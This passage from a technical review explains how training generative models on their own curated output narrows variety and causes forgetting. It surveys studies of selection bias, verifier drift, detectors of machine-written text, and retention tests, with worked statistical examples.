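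Mild preferences are enough to remove most of the variety in a model's output. Suppose a model draws equally in two styles, and each user chooses between two random images. When the styles differ, users choose style A 60% of the time. If each new model copies the chosen images, style B falls from 50% of the output to 45% after one round, 11% after ten and about 1% after twenty. Users would still choose style B in 40% of direct comparisons.

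*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (2024) proves that repeated selection by a fixed reward model maximises expected reward. Yi and colleagues point out that this also makes diversity collapse, because the output converges to whatever has the highest reward. The 2024 paper shows that the training loop can remain stable if every round includes some real data.

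*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) observed this shift in a model trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Users in the simulation liked airplanes best, and the model produced more and more of them. The researchers also simulated an attacker who altered 20% of the preference comparisons. Adding a limited amount of real data didn't protect the model.

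### Filtering against a narrow reference

A verifier that encodes no preference can still be biased because it was built on too little data. For instance, a hospital that compares synthetic scans with those of its own patients may reject accurate images of diseases it rarely treats. Qiao, Du and colleagues (2026) show in *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* that such selection can undo the protection that accumulating data would otherwise provide.

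Suppose a pool starts with real data from a bell curve. In each round, a developer fits a new curve to the pool, generates points from it and adds the quarter of them closest to the original mean. If each round adds as many points as the original dataset contained, the variance of the pool falls to about 10% of its original value after ten rounds and about 1% after 100. The real data stay in the pool, but tightly clustered points increasingly outnumber them. Without selection, a pool that grew by 100 points per round would keep about 98% of its original variance on average, however many rounds followed.

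Qiao and colleagues prove that under repeated selection towards a fixed target, the mean converges to the target and the variance shrinks to zero as a power law, while the distance from the original distribution stays bounded. This counts as collapse if collapse means vanishing variance, but not if it means unbounded error.

They also trained diffusion models with reference sets in which some classes were far more common than others. In each round, they generated four times as many images as they needed and added the selected quarter to a pool, from which they drew the next training set. The table shows FID (lower is better), followed by recall, which measures how much of the variety in real images the model covers. STL-10 is another collection of photographs in ten classes.

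| Selection | CIFAR-10 | STL-10 | CelebA faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 106, 0.48 | 95, 0.53 | 96, 0.28 |
| Closest to the local average | 116, 0.35 | 111, 0.58 | 87, 0.46 |
| Best match to the local covariance | 115, 0.47 | 131, 0.55 | 92, 0.51 |
| Several parties' references combined | 71, 0.58 | 65, 0.71 | 69, 0.71 |

Selecting images by comparing them with a local reference worsened FID for CIFAR-10 and STL-10 but improved it for CelebA. Recall improved for CelebA and slightly for STL-10. The clearest damage was on CIFAR-10, where choosing images close to the local average reduced recall from 0.48 to 0.35. The experiment's conditions were harsher than the theory's because the pool excluded the original training images.

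Combining references from several parties gave the best results on all three datasets. The method lets hospitals, for example, build a shared reference without exchanging their original images. However, Qiao and colleagues acknowledge that a formal privacy guarantee would need more protection.

### Retraining the verifier

The cases so far keep the verifier fixed while the generator changes. A fixed verifier may become outdated as the generator learns to produce new kinds of output, so developers may want to retrain it too. The effect of retraining depends on where the new labels come from.

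If a developer trains each new verifier on the previous one's decisions, the new verifier can at best copy its predecessor and learn nothing new. If each new verifier reverses 5% of those decisions at random, the errors build up. A verifier that initially accepts 90% of correct outputs and 20% of wrong ones will accept 74% and 32% after five retrainings. On the original generator's output, 30% of which is correct, the share of accepted outputs that are correct would fall from 66% to 49%. The verifier's breakdown point would fall from 82% to just under the generator's error rate of 70%.

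Errors that the generator and verifier share are harder to notice than random ones. If the verifier accepts a wrong output and it enters both models' training sets as a good example, the generator becomes more likely to produce it and the verifier more likely to accept it. The acceptance rate then rises even though accuracy doesn't.

*Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement* (2026) describes a similar failure in which verifier scores rise but accuracy stagnates as a model repeatedly revises an answer in response to the verifier's feedback. The paper argues that verifiers are hard to improve because there is no ready training signal for catching a model's own errors. V-STaR avoids this problem in mathematics because an answer key labels the solutions that train its verifier.

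Human judges' preferences can also change during the loop, as people get used to what models produce. Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026) model this feedback mathematically in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*. If training relies entirely on outputs that users have selected, any one of several outputs can take over, depending on which has an early advantage. Adding enough reference data in each round makes the loop settle on the same mix wherever it starts. Developers can influence that mix through their choice of reference data, which can also introduce bias.

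## Checks on generated data before training

Answer keys, confidence thresholds and learned verifiers are all *admission checks*, tests that generated data must pass before a developer trains on it. They evaluate one example at a time. Other admission checks measure how predictable a text is to a language model, look for signs that a machine wrote it, or search for duplicates.

A developer can also check the dataset as a whole. They can compare the shares of classes, topics or difficulty levels with a target, measure how varied the data is, or calculate its distance from a reference set of real data.

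### Why checks of single examples can't find a gap

Suppose two sets each contain 10,000 solved mathematics problems, and geometry should make up 5% of each. Set A contains 500 geometry problems. Set B contains only 150, with 350 extra algebra problems in place of the missing geometry problems. Every solution in both sets is correct.

1. A check of a single example gives the same verdict whatever else is in the dataset.
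2. Every solution is correct, so an answer key accepts all 10,000 in set A and all 10,000 in set B.
3. The two sets therefore produce identical results, and no analysis of those results can tell them apart.

A more accurate check wouldn't help, because the answer key in this example already has no mistakes. Searching for duplicates wouldn't help either. It compares examples with each other but finds only what occurs too often, and the extra algebra problems may all be different.

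A developer labels problems by topic one at a time, but counting the labels checks the whole set. The developer needs a target to compare the count with, such as 5% of problems for a given topic. That target has to come from real data or from a decision about what the model should learn, because no single problem shows how common its topic should be.

### How many examples to count

If a program can label all 10,000 problems, the shortage of geometry problems in set B is unmistakable. Random samples of this size from a source with 5% geometry would average 500 geometry problems, with a standard deviation of about 22, so set B's 150 is 16 standard deviations below average.

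If a person has to label the problems, the developer may check only 100. A healthy set would then yield five geometry problems on average, and set B would yield 1.5. Suppose the rule is to raise an alarm if the sample contains one geometry problem or none. For set B, the probability of an alarm is

0.985¹⁰⁰ + 100 × 0.015 × 0.985⁹⁹ ≈ 0.56

The check therefore misses the gap 44% of the time. The same formula with 0.95 and 0.05 gives a false alarm rate of about 4% for a healthy set. A looser rule catches more gaps but raises more false alarms, while a larger sample lowers both error rates.

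| Problems checked | Alarm if geometry count is at most | Gap detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 56% | 4% |
| 100 | 2 | 81% | 12% |
| 500 | 15 | over 99% | 2% |

False alarms add up when a developer checks many topics. If 20 topics each make up 5% of a set and the developer applies the first rule to all of them, about half of healthy samples will raise at least one alarm.

Even a full count is less reliable for very rare types. If a type should make up 0.1% of 10,000 examples and has fallen to 0.03%, the expected count drops from ten to three. An alarm that triggers at a count of three or fewer would detect the drop only about 65% of the time.

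Labelling errors can hide a gap completely. If a classifier recognises all geometry problems but also labels 3.5% of the others as geometry, the measured share for set B will be about 5%. Measuring the target with the same classifier helps, because the measured share for a healthy set would be about 8%. But the number of errors can change between generations, as in the Fashion-MNIST experiment with generated bags.

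### Detecting machine-written text

If developers knew which texts a machine had written, they could give those texts less weight in training. In *Machine-generated text detection prevents language model collapse*, Drayson, Yilmaz and Lampos (2025) trained ModernBERT, a small language model, to estimate how likely a text is to be machine-written, using human texts and texts from 27 language models. Given one human and one machine text from the same kinds of sources as the training data, the detector rated the machine text as more likely to be machine-written 98.6% of the time. This fell to 94.3% for text from four new domains and from GPT-4, whose output was not in the training data.

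Instead of discarding suspicious texts, the method draws a new training set at random. Each text's chance of selection is proportional to

(1 − q)^b

Here q is the detector's estimated probability that a machine wrote the text, and a larger b favours apparently human-written texts more strongly. The new set is 1.5 times as large as the original pool, and no text can appear in it more than ten times.

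The team tested the method over nine generations with GPT-2 and SmolLM2, a model with 360 million parameters, fine-tuning both on Wikipedia articles. They chose sampling methods that had caused severe or consistent damage in earlier runs. With equal amounts of human and synthetic text, weighting lowered GPT-2's final perplexity by 26% under unrestricted sampling and by 4% under top-k sampling, which draws each token from the 50 most probable ones. For SmolLM2, the reductions were 1.5% to 2.5%.

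The weighted models even outperformed models trained on the human texts alone, but this may be due to longer training. The weighted set contained three times as many texts as the human part of the pool. If the detector excluded most synthetic texts, each human text would have appeared about three times in the weighted set, compared with once in a single pass through the human texts alone.

The paper also overstates the improvement in the generated text. It reports better quality on every measure, except for GPT-2 with unrestricted sampling. But in two of the three data mixtures tested with SmolLM2 at a temperature of 0.9, weighting reduced the text's similarity to human writing by 10% and 13%.

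A developer can use the detector without knowing where the texts in the pool came from or having access to the models that wrote them. But the detector doesn't show which topics are missing, and it could create new gaps. A topic's share falls from 5% to 2.6% if human texts on it look machine-like and receive half the usual weight. The experiments by Drayson and colleagues cover only two small models and one Wikipedia dataset, and they don't show how well the detector recognises text from models much newer than GPT-4.

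### Text that is too predictable

Perplexity alone is an unreliable sign of machine authorship because the sampling method can raise or lower it. In the unweighted runs with GPT-2, top-k sampling made later texts more predictable to the model trained on human articles, while unrestricted sampling made them less predictable and often incoherent. A filter that removed the most predictable texts would miss much of the damage in the unrestricted runs.

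Zibakhsh Shabgahi, Aghazadeh and colleagues (2025), in *FORTIFAI*, apply such a filter to single tokens during training. If the model already gives the correct next token a probability above a threshold such as 0.9, training ignores that token. A confidence threshold for pseudo-labels does the opposite and keeps the confident guesses. The idea came from an experiment in which a fine-tuned one-billion-parameter Llama model was much more confident in its own text than in text it hadn't seen.

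The team reports that models trained in this way tolerated more than 2.3 times as much synthetic data before they began to collapse. The method requires access to the model being trained, but no information about where the text came from. However, high confidence doesn't prove that a machine wrote the text, because human writing also contains many predictable words.

The threshold must also match how much variety the loop loses. Suppose sampling from a bell curve shrinks the variance by 10% each round. Discarding the central 10% of the points before fitting the next curve offsets this almost exactly, but discarding the central 20% makes the variance grow by about 12% per round. In the team's own simulation, a threshold of 0.85 delayed the collapse, while 0.80 could make the variance grow without limit. To choose a suitable threshold, a developer would have to measure how the whole dataset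 is changing.

### Comparing a corpus with older text

*SynthSentry* scores a whole collection of texts with three statistics:

- *Lexical diversity* is the share of words that are different from each other.
- The *frequency tail* describes how quickly word sequences become rarer from the most common to the least common.
- *Disagreement* is how much three small language models differ in how predictable they find a text. They tend to differ less about machine-written text.

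The tool compares these statistics with their values in reference texts from before the widespread use of generative models. The score is

√((f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ))

where f contains the three statistics for the new collection, μ their averages in the reference texts, and Σ their variances and correlations. With a single statistic, this would be the number of standard deviations from the average. Including the correlations prevents the score from counting the same change twice.

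In a test with 36 small collections, the score had a rank correlation of 0.93 with the true share of synthetic text. Lexical diversity alone did better, at 0.97. The paper argues that the other two statistics matter more for fluent text, but this test couldn't show that because its synthetic texts were repetitive, handwritten templates that are easy to recognise by their vocabulary.

Setting the alarm threshold takes more reference documents than calculating the averages. When the researchers set the threshold with the same 15 documents they had used for the averages, the tool flagged 21% of clean legal, clinical and encyclopaedic documents, although the target was 5%. With a separate set of 100 documents, it flagged between 4% and 7% of clean documents of each type. Most of the documents treated as human-written also came from templates, so real ones might give different results. The researchers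 caution that they did not test writing by non-native speakers or texts in plain language, which may have a small vocabulary for good reasons.

Removing suspicious text can also remove text a developer wants to keep. In one experiment, researchers mixed eight invented facts into a small collection in which 70% of the text was synthetic, then deleted the most suspicious parts before training a model. Deleting up to 60% of the text didn't affect the model's recall of the facts. At 75%, the filter started deleting the facts, leaving six of the eight in one version and five in the other. The synthetic text hadn't noticeably impaired recall before filtering, so the experiment couldn't show any benefit from removing it.

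*SynthSentry* is also poorly suited to detecting when a small group of documents is missing. Before averaging each statistic, it excludes the 10% of documents with the highest values and the 10% with the lowest. If the documents on a rare topic have extreme values, the topic could disappear with little effect on the score.

The tool works without access to the model that generated the text, but its three scoring models would take roughly 150 to 290 days to check a billion tokens on a single processor core. The researchers haven't yet compared the tool with existing detectors or tested it on text from several generations of a training loop.

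### Selecting images for variety

Entropy measures the variety of a whole dataset. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* estimates the entropy of an image dataset from the distance between each image and its nearest neighbour. For a fixed number of images, the estimate depends only on the average logarithm of these distances, so it falls when images gather in tight clusters, even if the clusters are as far apart as before.

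In a training loop with CIFAR-10 photographs, diffusion models produced new images at first but later copied their training images. The researchers measured novelty as the average distance between generated images and their nearest training images. The logarithm of this distance correlated strongly with the entropy of the training set (0.91) but much more weakly with its variance, so variance would have been a less useful warning sign.

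The paper proposes a way to select more varied training sets. It starts with a random image and repeatedly adds the candidate farthest from all the images chosen so far. A milder version accepts any image that is far enough from those already chosen and lowers the required distance until the set is full. Both methods have the opposite bias to choosing images close to the average, an approach that reduced variety in experiments by Qiao and colleagues.

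When the pool contained both real images and images from earlier generations, the stricter method reached an FID of 44.7 in the eighth round, compared with 75.7 for random selection. Much of this gain probably came from selecting more real images. On a dataset of faces, 65% of the images it chose in the eighth round were real, while random selection would have given 12.5%. The method picked out real images without labels identifying them, because they were farther apart than the generated ones.

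High entropy doesn't guarantee the right proportions, however. In the toy example with four kinds of pet, the entropy of the categories is highest when each has a 25% share, but the correct share for ferrets is far lower. Distance also can't distinguish a rare image from a faulty one, since both may be far from all others. According to the paper, the stricter method can spread the data out too much and takes a lot of computation.

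The method needs a model that converts images into comparable features, but it doesn't need a separate reference set or labels for real and synthetic images. The researchers tested it only on three collections of small images. It can select only from the available pool, so it can't restore a type of image the pool no longer contains.

### Forecasting the loss of rare cases

Counting rare cases can reveal a loss only after it has happened. Zhang and colleagues, who ran the experiment with generated bags, developed a way to estimate the risk before running the full loop:

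1. They define a rare type and a core that contains its most typical examples.
2. They run a few short loops, then train many separate models on sets with different numbers of rare examples. For each model, they measure how often it generates rare and core examples.
3. They calculate how many rare examples the next training set is likely to contain, given its mix of real data and model output.
4. They repeat this calculation for six rounds and estimate the probability that the core ends up below half its share in the real data.

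Suppose a training set contains 40 real examples and 88 generated by a model. If the rare type makes up 5% of the real data but only 3% of the model's output, the set will contain 40 × 0.05 + 88 × 0.03, or about 4.6, rare examples on average. The chance that it contains none is 0.95⁴⁰ × 0.97⁸⁸, or just under 1%. The measurements from the second step then show what a model is likely to generate after training on each possible number of rare examples.

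The team finalized its predictions before running the loops that tested them. In one experiment with artificial data points, they added random noise to the model's output before the next round of training. They predicted that the core would fall below the limit in 25.6% of loops with moderate noise on every generated point, and in 50.2% with stronger noise on a quarter of the points. The observed rates were 26.4% and 52.4%. The noise had the same average variance in both cases, so average variance alone wasn't enough to predict the risk.

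The forecasts had an average error of 2.6 to 5.7 percentage points for nine of ten types of generative model, and 16.4 points for the tenth, a standard version of a diffusion method called DDIM. That model's response to the same number of rare examples changed over the rounds, so measurements from single rounds predicted later rounds poorly. A separate stability test detected this drift.

The method requires real reference data and many training runs of the generator, which would take a lot of compute for a large language model. It also covers only rare types that someone has defined in advance. The evidence comes from the team's own tests with artificial points and small images of clothing. In the main experiments, each training set contained only 128 examples. Larger sets would reduce the role of chance in the counts, but they could also contain many more rare types to define and track.

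### When the filter learns from pseudo-labels

A check can also fail because it relies on data from the loop. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* studies filters that select variables instead of examples. Before fitting a model, a researcher may keep only the variables most strongly associated with the label. These filters are common when a dataset has far more variables than observations. One dataset in the paper has 4,088 gene-activity variables but only 71 observations.

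If the labels come from a model that learned from another model's labels, this ranking shows which genes help to predict the latest model's guesses instead of the real outcome. A relevant gene can then fall in the ranking until the filter removes it. The final model can't use that gene even if the researcher later trains it on real labels.

The simplest case in the paper has p independent variables and no noise in the generated labels. Each model learns from r examples, fewer than p, which on average multiplies the strength of the original signal by r/p. With 1,000 variables and 500 examples, about 3% of the signal remains after five generations. The relevant variables still rank highest on average, but their advantage becomes too small to detect in a limited sample.

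After many generations, the filter does about as well as random selection. If it keeps 50 of 1,000 variables, the chance that it keeps three relevant variables is about 1 in 8,500. When variables are correlated, irrelevant ones can even rank above relevant ones on average. In that case, a larger sample with the same kind of labels makes the filter select the wrong variables more consistently.

The researchers tested three filters on the gene data, using 100 random splits into training and test sets. Over the generations, the selected genes overlapped less and less with those selected from real labels. Models restricted to these genes also made worse predictions, even when trained on real labels.

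Keeping real labels for half of the observations generally reduced the damage. Accumulating the labels from all generations, including the original real ones, gave the best predictions when the final model also trained on the available mix of labels. But it preserved the original selection of genes less reliably for one of the filters. The theory also shows that accumulation can't guarantee the right selection, because the later labels still depend on what the first model learned from limited real data.

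Checking only the gene measurements in each observation for signs of machine authorship would not detect this problem, because those measurements are all real. A researcher needs some real labels to see how the selection has changed. The paper also includes an experiment on classifying cell types, but its results don't show how often similar failures occur in filters for text or images.

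## Forgetting, and the tests run after an update

Training on a dataset that passes every admission check can still cause catastrophic forgetting, because the dataset may contain nothing that preserves the model's older skills. A developer has to test the updated model to find this damage.

### How correct data can erase a skill

Forgetting can happen even in a model with two weights that predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. Suppose the model has learned the weights w₁ = 2 and w₂ = 0, which give the correct answer, 2, for the inputs (1, 1). A developer then trains it on a new example, the inputs (1, 0) with the answer 1. The second input is 0, so training can't change w₂, and w₁ falls from 2 to 1. The model now answers the new example correctly but predicts 1 instead of 2 for the old one.

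Both examples are correct, and the model can fit both with w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 1. Training on both together leads to these weights, but training on the new example alone gives no reason to raise w₂. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) argues that large models can likewise learn a new task without forgetting if training also covers past data. It found that forgetting also depends on the model's capacity, the size of the dataset and the learning rates.

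Training on correct examples can cause new errors because of the examples' style. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) analyses a simple classifier in which training fits the style of the examples as well as their content. This can shift the boundary between classes, so that the classifier gets wrong some cases it used to get right.

For language models, *Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning* (2026) traces most of the forgetting to "confident conflicts", where the model gives one next token a very high probability but the training text has another. If a model gives "cat" a 98% chance and the text has "feline", training weakens a prediction that may be useful elsewhere. When the researchers excluded such tokens from training, forgetting nearly disappeared on their benchmarks. But excluding them could also stop a model from learning to correct a factual error to which it gives a high probability,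 because that correction is a confident conflict too.

Confident conflicts are rare in a model's own output because a model seldom samples a token to which it assigns a very low probability. This is one reason to expect a model to forget less when trained on its own text than when trained on text written by people.

### Learning one passage after another

*Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) describes SEAL, a method in which Qwen2.5-7B reads a short passage, lists facts that follow from it, and trains on both the passage and the list. The model then answers questions about the passage without seeing it.

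The team also trained the model to write better notes. The model wrote five sets of notes for each of 50 passages, and the team trained separate copies of the model on each set. They tested the copies on questions about the passage and trained the model to write notes like the most useful set. After two rounds, they tested the model on new passages. The table shows the percentage of questions answered correctly.

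| Training material | One passage | 200 passages together |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7 | 32.7 |
| Passage only | 33.5 | 32.2 |
| Passage and the model's first notes | 39.7 | 41.0 |
| Passage and notes by GPT-4.1 | 46.3 | 39.4 |
| Passage and notes after two rounds (SEAL) | 47.0 | 43.8 |

In a separate experiment, the model learned eight passages in sequence, and the team retested it on all the earlier passages after each update. Scores on earlier passages gradually declined, but the model never collapsed completely. The standard errors were about 3 percentage points. If the errors in two scores are independent, the scores have to differ by more than about 8 points to stand out from chance, so the trend is better evidence of forgetting than any single drop.

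The model could learn 200 passages at once, so lack of capacity probably isn't the main cause. In that experiment, the notes on every passage stayed in the training data, whereas each update in the sequence used notes on only one passage. A set of notes also earned the same reward whether or not training on it damaged the model's knowledge of earlier passages.

### Current outputs and other people's answers

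Some studies compare reinforcement learning with imitation, in which a model learns to copy answers from another source. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry or the use of software tools. For imitation in mathematics and chemistry, the models copied correct answers from DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o. For reinforcement learning, the researchers used GRPO. They trained dozens of models with different settings to compare the two methods at equal accuracy on the new task.

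Reinforcement learning left the scores on six unrelated benchmarks nearly unchanged. Imitation lowered those scores as accuracy on the new task rose, most sharply for mathematics. For chemistry, the trade-off was much the same in models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters.

Shenfeld and colleagues explain the difference by how far the new model's answers move from the old model's. They measure this with the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence:

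distance = average over prompts of Σ old(y) × ln(old(y) / new(y))

Here old(y) and new(y) are the probabilities that the two models give to an answer y, and the sum covers all possible answers. The distance is 0 if the models behave identically.

They tested this idea on a small network that had learned to classify both digits and clothes. They trained it further on digits only, accepting any even label for an even digit and any odd label for an odd digit, so many different labelings were correct. The distance on the digit task accounted for 96% of the variation in how much the network forgot about clothes, while measures of how far the weights had moved accounted for 34% to 58%. In the language-model experiments, the distance accounted for 71%.

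The team also calculated which fully correct labels were closest to the network's original answers. A network trained to imitate these labels forgot even less than one trained by reinforcement learning, so the choice of answers mattered more than the training method.

In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) compared the methods on instruction following (IFEval), general knowledge (MMLU) and arithmetic puzzles (Countdown). The imitating models were trained to copy correct answers from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. In each cell of the table, the first number is the gain in accuracy on the target task, and the second is the average drop on other tasks, including mathematics and safety tests, so a negative second number means an improvement.

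| Model and method | IFEval | MMLU | Countdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, imitation | 25.2, 27.8 | 11.1, 38.5 | 25.5, 36.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, REINFORCE | 17.8, 7.7 | 8.6, −0.1 | 7.5, −0.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GRPO | 18.4, 3.4 | 14.6, −0.2 | 60.4, −0.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, imitation | 24.2, 5.6 | 9.4, 14.6 | 10.4, 29.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, REINFORCE | 5.7, 2.9 | 6.4, −0.6 | 11.9, −0.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, GRPO | 17.0, 0.2 | 8.4, 0.2 | 29.2, −0.3 |

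Llama gained 60.4 points on Countdown under GRPO without getting worse elsewhere, so slow learning can't explain the small drops under GRPO. Removing the explicit penalty for distance from the original model made little difference, except for Llama models trained on IFEval.

How much the model forgot depended on when it generated its training answers. When it generated them once, before training, and learned from the correct ones, it still forgot severely. When it generated new answers at the start of every pass through the data, it forgot little or nothing and matched or exceeded the accuracy from imitation. One possible reason is that repeated training on a fixed set of answers pushes the model towards those exact texts, even after it has learned to solve the problems. A learning rate ten times lower also reduced forgetting, but the model didn't reach the same accuracy on the target task.

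Researchers disagree about how well KL divergence predicts forgetting. Chen, Razin and colleagues found that the relationship didn't always hold. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) found a moderate positive correlation on one dataset and often a negative one on another. But each correlation came from only six models, so it needs a magnitude above about 0.81 to be statistically significant.

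Reinforcement learning doesn't guarantee retention either. *Forgetting is Everywhere* (2025) cites earlier work in which reinforcement learning methods overwrote strategies a model had learned.

### Learning while writing

In *test-time training*, a model updates some of its weights while it processes a long text, so it can retain information after the text has left its working memory. If the model is also writing the text, it trains on its own output many times within a single document.

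In *Self-Generated Feedback Destabilizes Test-Time Training*, Luo, Li and Ghanem (2026) studied this loop with streams of about 128,000 tokens. Each stream began with about 8,000 tokens from a real book. The model then wrote in chunks of 1,024 tokens and updated its weights after each one. At intervals, they measured the model's loss on later passages from the same book, then restored its previous state so that the test couldn't affect the stream. In the control condition, the model read its own chunks but discarded the updates.

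The table shows how much more the loss rose when the model kept the updates. It also shows the result when a frozen copy of the original model wrote the text and a separate copy learned from it.

| Model size | Extra loss, own text | Equivalent factor in perplexity | Extra loss, frozen writer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 3.01 | 20 | 0.05 |
| 760 million | 6.00 | 400 | 0.07 |
| 3 billion | 0.40 | 1.5 | – |

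Freezing the model that wrote the synthetic text removed over 98% of the damage for the two smaller models, although the learner still trained on synthetic text after every chunk. Most of the harm came from each update also changing the text used for later updates. The learner trained on the frozen model's text moved farther from its starting weights than the one in the full loop, so the size of the weight change doesn't explain the damage.

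The damage built up slowly. After the first 8,000 generated tokens, the model that kept its updates was still close to the control, so a short test would have missed the problem. The sampling method also made the loop worse by removing some improbable tokens. Sampling from the full distribution reduced the final gap for the smallest model from 3.01 to 1.45, but the loss was still rising.

To separate the effects of reading and training, the team gave a saved stream of degraded text to a model that hadn't written it. Reading the text raised the model's loss on real text by 1.61, compared with 3.87 when the model also trained on it.

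The harm was concentrated in a few streams. Late in the streams, training on a degraded passage raised the loss by 0.75 on average, but the median increase was only 0.006. Of the 72 measurements at that point, 12 were increases above 0.5, and all 12 came from four of the 24 saved streams. A developer who tested only one or two streams could easily have missed the problem.

The experiment also shows that updates aren't always harmful. When the same kind of model trained on real text, its predictions improved. Qwen3-4B, with an ordinary training method, also improved when trained on real text but got worse when trained on its own text, with an extra loss of 1.23. At a tenth of the learning rate, the harm was too small to distinguish from chance.

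### Protection and narrowing at the same time

Training a model on its own outputs can protect its older skills while reducing the variety of its answers. Suppose a model solves a problem by method A in 36% of attempts and by method B in 4%, and fails in the other 60%. The table shows four ways to raise its success rate to 80%.

| Result of training | Method A | Method B | Wrong | Distance from old model |
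|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same ratio of A to B | 72% | 8% | 20% | 0.38 |
| B almost lost | 79.2% | 0.8% | 20% | 0.44 |
| A and B equally common | 40% | 40% | 20% | 0.53 |
| Mostly B | 8% | 72% | 20% | 1.09 |

*Denser ≠ Better* (2026) shows in general that, of all models with a given success rate, the one closest to the original keeps the old proportions among correct answers and among wrong ones. If a developer filters a very large sample of the model's own answers for correctness, A and B stay in their old ratio of nine to one. Demonstrations by someone who prefers B would move the model much farther from the original. If distance predicts forgetting, training on the model's own answers is safer for its other skills.

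But method B can almost disappear even when the distance increases only slightly. If the training set contains eight correct solutions to the problem, there is a 43% chance that none of them uses B. A low temperature or a biased verifier would increase that chance. This is compatible with the RLVR results, where pass@1 rose while pass@256 fell.

Training a model on its own outputs doesn't always protect its other skills. The OLMo-2 models' benchmark scores fell after such training. The two experiments on when the outputs are generated seem to contradict each other. Chen, Razin and colleagues found that outputs from the current model were safer to train on than outputs from the original model, while Luo and colleagues found the opposite.

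The difference may come from the checks and the prompts. Chen, Razin and colleagues kept only correct answers, and every answer began from a prompt in the dataset. In the long streams, no check removed errors, and each chunk continued the model's own previous text. Training on a model's current outputs may therefore be safe only as long as something outside the model keeps correcting the process.

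### A retention test

A *retention test* checks whether an updated model can still do what it did before. A developer can set one up in five steps:

1. Before the loop starts, set aside real test items, including plenty of rare cases, and keep them out of all training data and prompts.
2. Run the old and new models on the same items, with the same instructions, sampling settings and scoring method.
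3. Report each rare group separately.
4. Measure pass@k and the variety of the outputs as well as accuracy.
5. Decide before seeing any results which changes would lead to rejecting the update.

The third step matters because an average can rise while a rare skill disappears:

| Group | Share of items | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common cases | 95% | 80% | 82% |
| Rare cases | 5% | 40% | 20% |
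| All items | 100% | 78.0% | 78.9% |

Out of 10,000 items, the new model solves 190 more of the common items and 100 fewer of the rare ones. A developer who saw only the bottom row would accept the update, although the model has lost half its accuracy on rare cases.

A model can lose the ability to solve some rare problems even if its accuracy on them as a group stays the same. Suppose the old model has a 40% chance of solving each rare problem, while the new one always solves 40% of them and never solves the rest. Both have an accuracy of 40%, but pass@8, the share of problems solved at least once in eight attempts, falls from 98% to 40%. For tasks without a correct answer, such as writing stories, counting distinct word sequences or plots can measure variety.

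A model may fail a test item because of the prompt format rather than a lost skill, as in the experiment by Keisha and colleagues. Chen, Razin and colleagues cite work in which a different prompt or a little retraining recovered abilities that seemed lost. Testing the same items with two kinds of prompt helps to distinguish a format problem from a lost skill. Shenfeld and colleagues instead compared models' internal representations of random Wikipedia paragraphs. On a scale where 1 means the same structure, similarity to the original model was 0.94 after reinforcement learning and 0.56 after imitation, so in their experiment imitation had changed more than just the answer format.

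### Backward transfer and distance

When a model learns several tasks in sequence, *backward transfer* measures how later updates affect earlier tasks. If a(j, i) is the accuracy on task i after update j, backward transfer after T updates is

[(a(T, 1) − a(1, 1)) + … + (a(T, T − 1) − a(T − 1, T − 1))] / (T − 1)

Negative backward transfer means forgetting. Suppose a model correctly answers 50% of the questions about each of two passages just after learning that passage. After it learns a third passage, its scores on the first two fall to 38% and 44%. Backward transfer is then (−12 − 6)/2 = −9 percentage points. The formula covers only tasks learned during the sequence. For skills the model had before the loop started, the developer compares the model's current accuracy with its original accuracy.

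Backward transfer is also an average, so a gain of 10 points on one task cancels a loss of 10 points on another. A table of each task's score after every update avoids this. Zweiger and colleagues used such a table to report their test with eight passages.

The KL distance between the old and new models can reveal changes before accuracy falls. Long answers have too many possible texts to sum over, but a developer can estimate the distance by sampling answers from the old model. For each answer, they subtract the new model's log probability from the old model's, then average the differences.

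If a developer measures the distance on prompts from the old task, it also limits how much accuracy on that task can have changed. The proof in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) uses a standard inequality, which gives

change in accuracy ≤ √(distance / 2)

The distance for a whole answer is the sum of the distances for its tokens. An average of 0.0001 per token adds up to 0.02 over 200 tokens, so average accuracy can't have fallen by more than 10 points. But if the whole change is in a rare group that makes up 5% of the prompts, the distance within that group is 0.4, and its accuracy could have fallen by up to 45 points. The distance therefore also needs to be calculated separately for each rare group.

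### How many rare items to test

Small losses require large tests. Suppose a developer wants to detect a fall in accuracy from p₁ to p₂ with a two-sided test at the 5% level and an 80% chance of success. If the two models answer different sets of items, each set needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

For a fall from 40% to 35%, this gives 7.85 × (0.24 + 0.2275) / 0.0025, or about 1,470 rare items per model. If rare cases make up 5% of a random test set, the full set would need about 29,400 items. Collecting rare cases deliberately usually takes less work. For a fall from 40% to 20%, about 80 rare items are enough.

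Testing both models on the same items can considerably reduce the number of items needed, because items that both solve or both fail provide no information about the difference between them. Suppose the new model loses 10% of the rare items and gains 5%, so the outcomes differ on 15%. About 470 items are then enough to detect the net fall of 5 points. If the models' successes are unrelated, the outcomes differ on 47% of the items and pairing hardly helps.

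These numbers apply only if the questions are independent. Five questions about the same passage may all fail for the same reason, so 1,470 such questions contain less information than 1,470 questions about different passages. Sampling many answers to each question improves the estimate for that question, but it doesn't replace a wider range of questions.

The sample size also affects which rejection rule makes sense. With 100 rare items per model, an unpaired test would detect the fall from 40% to 35% only about 11% of the time. With a test this small, a rule that rejects updates only after a statistically significant fall would accept most updates that cause a fall of this size.

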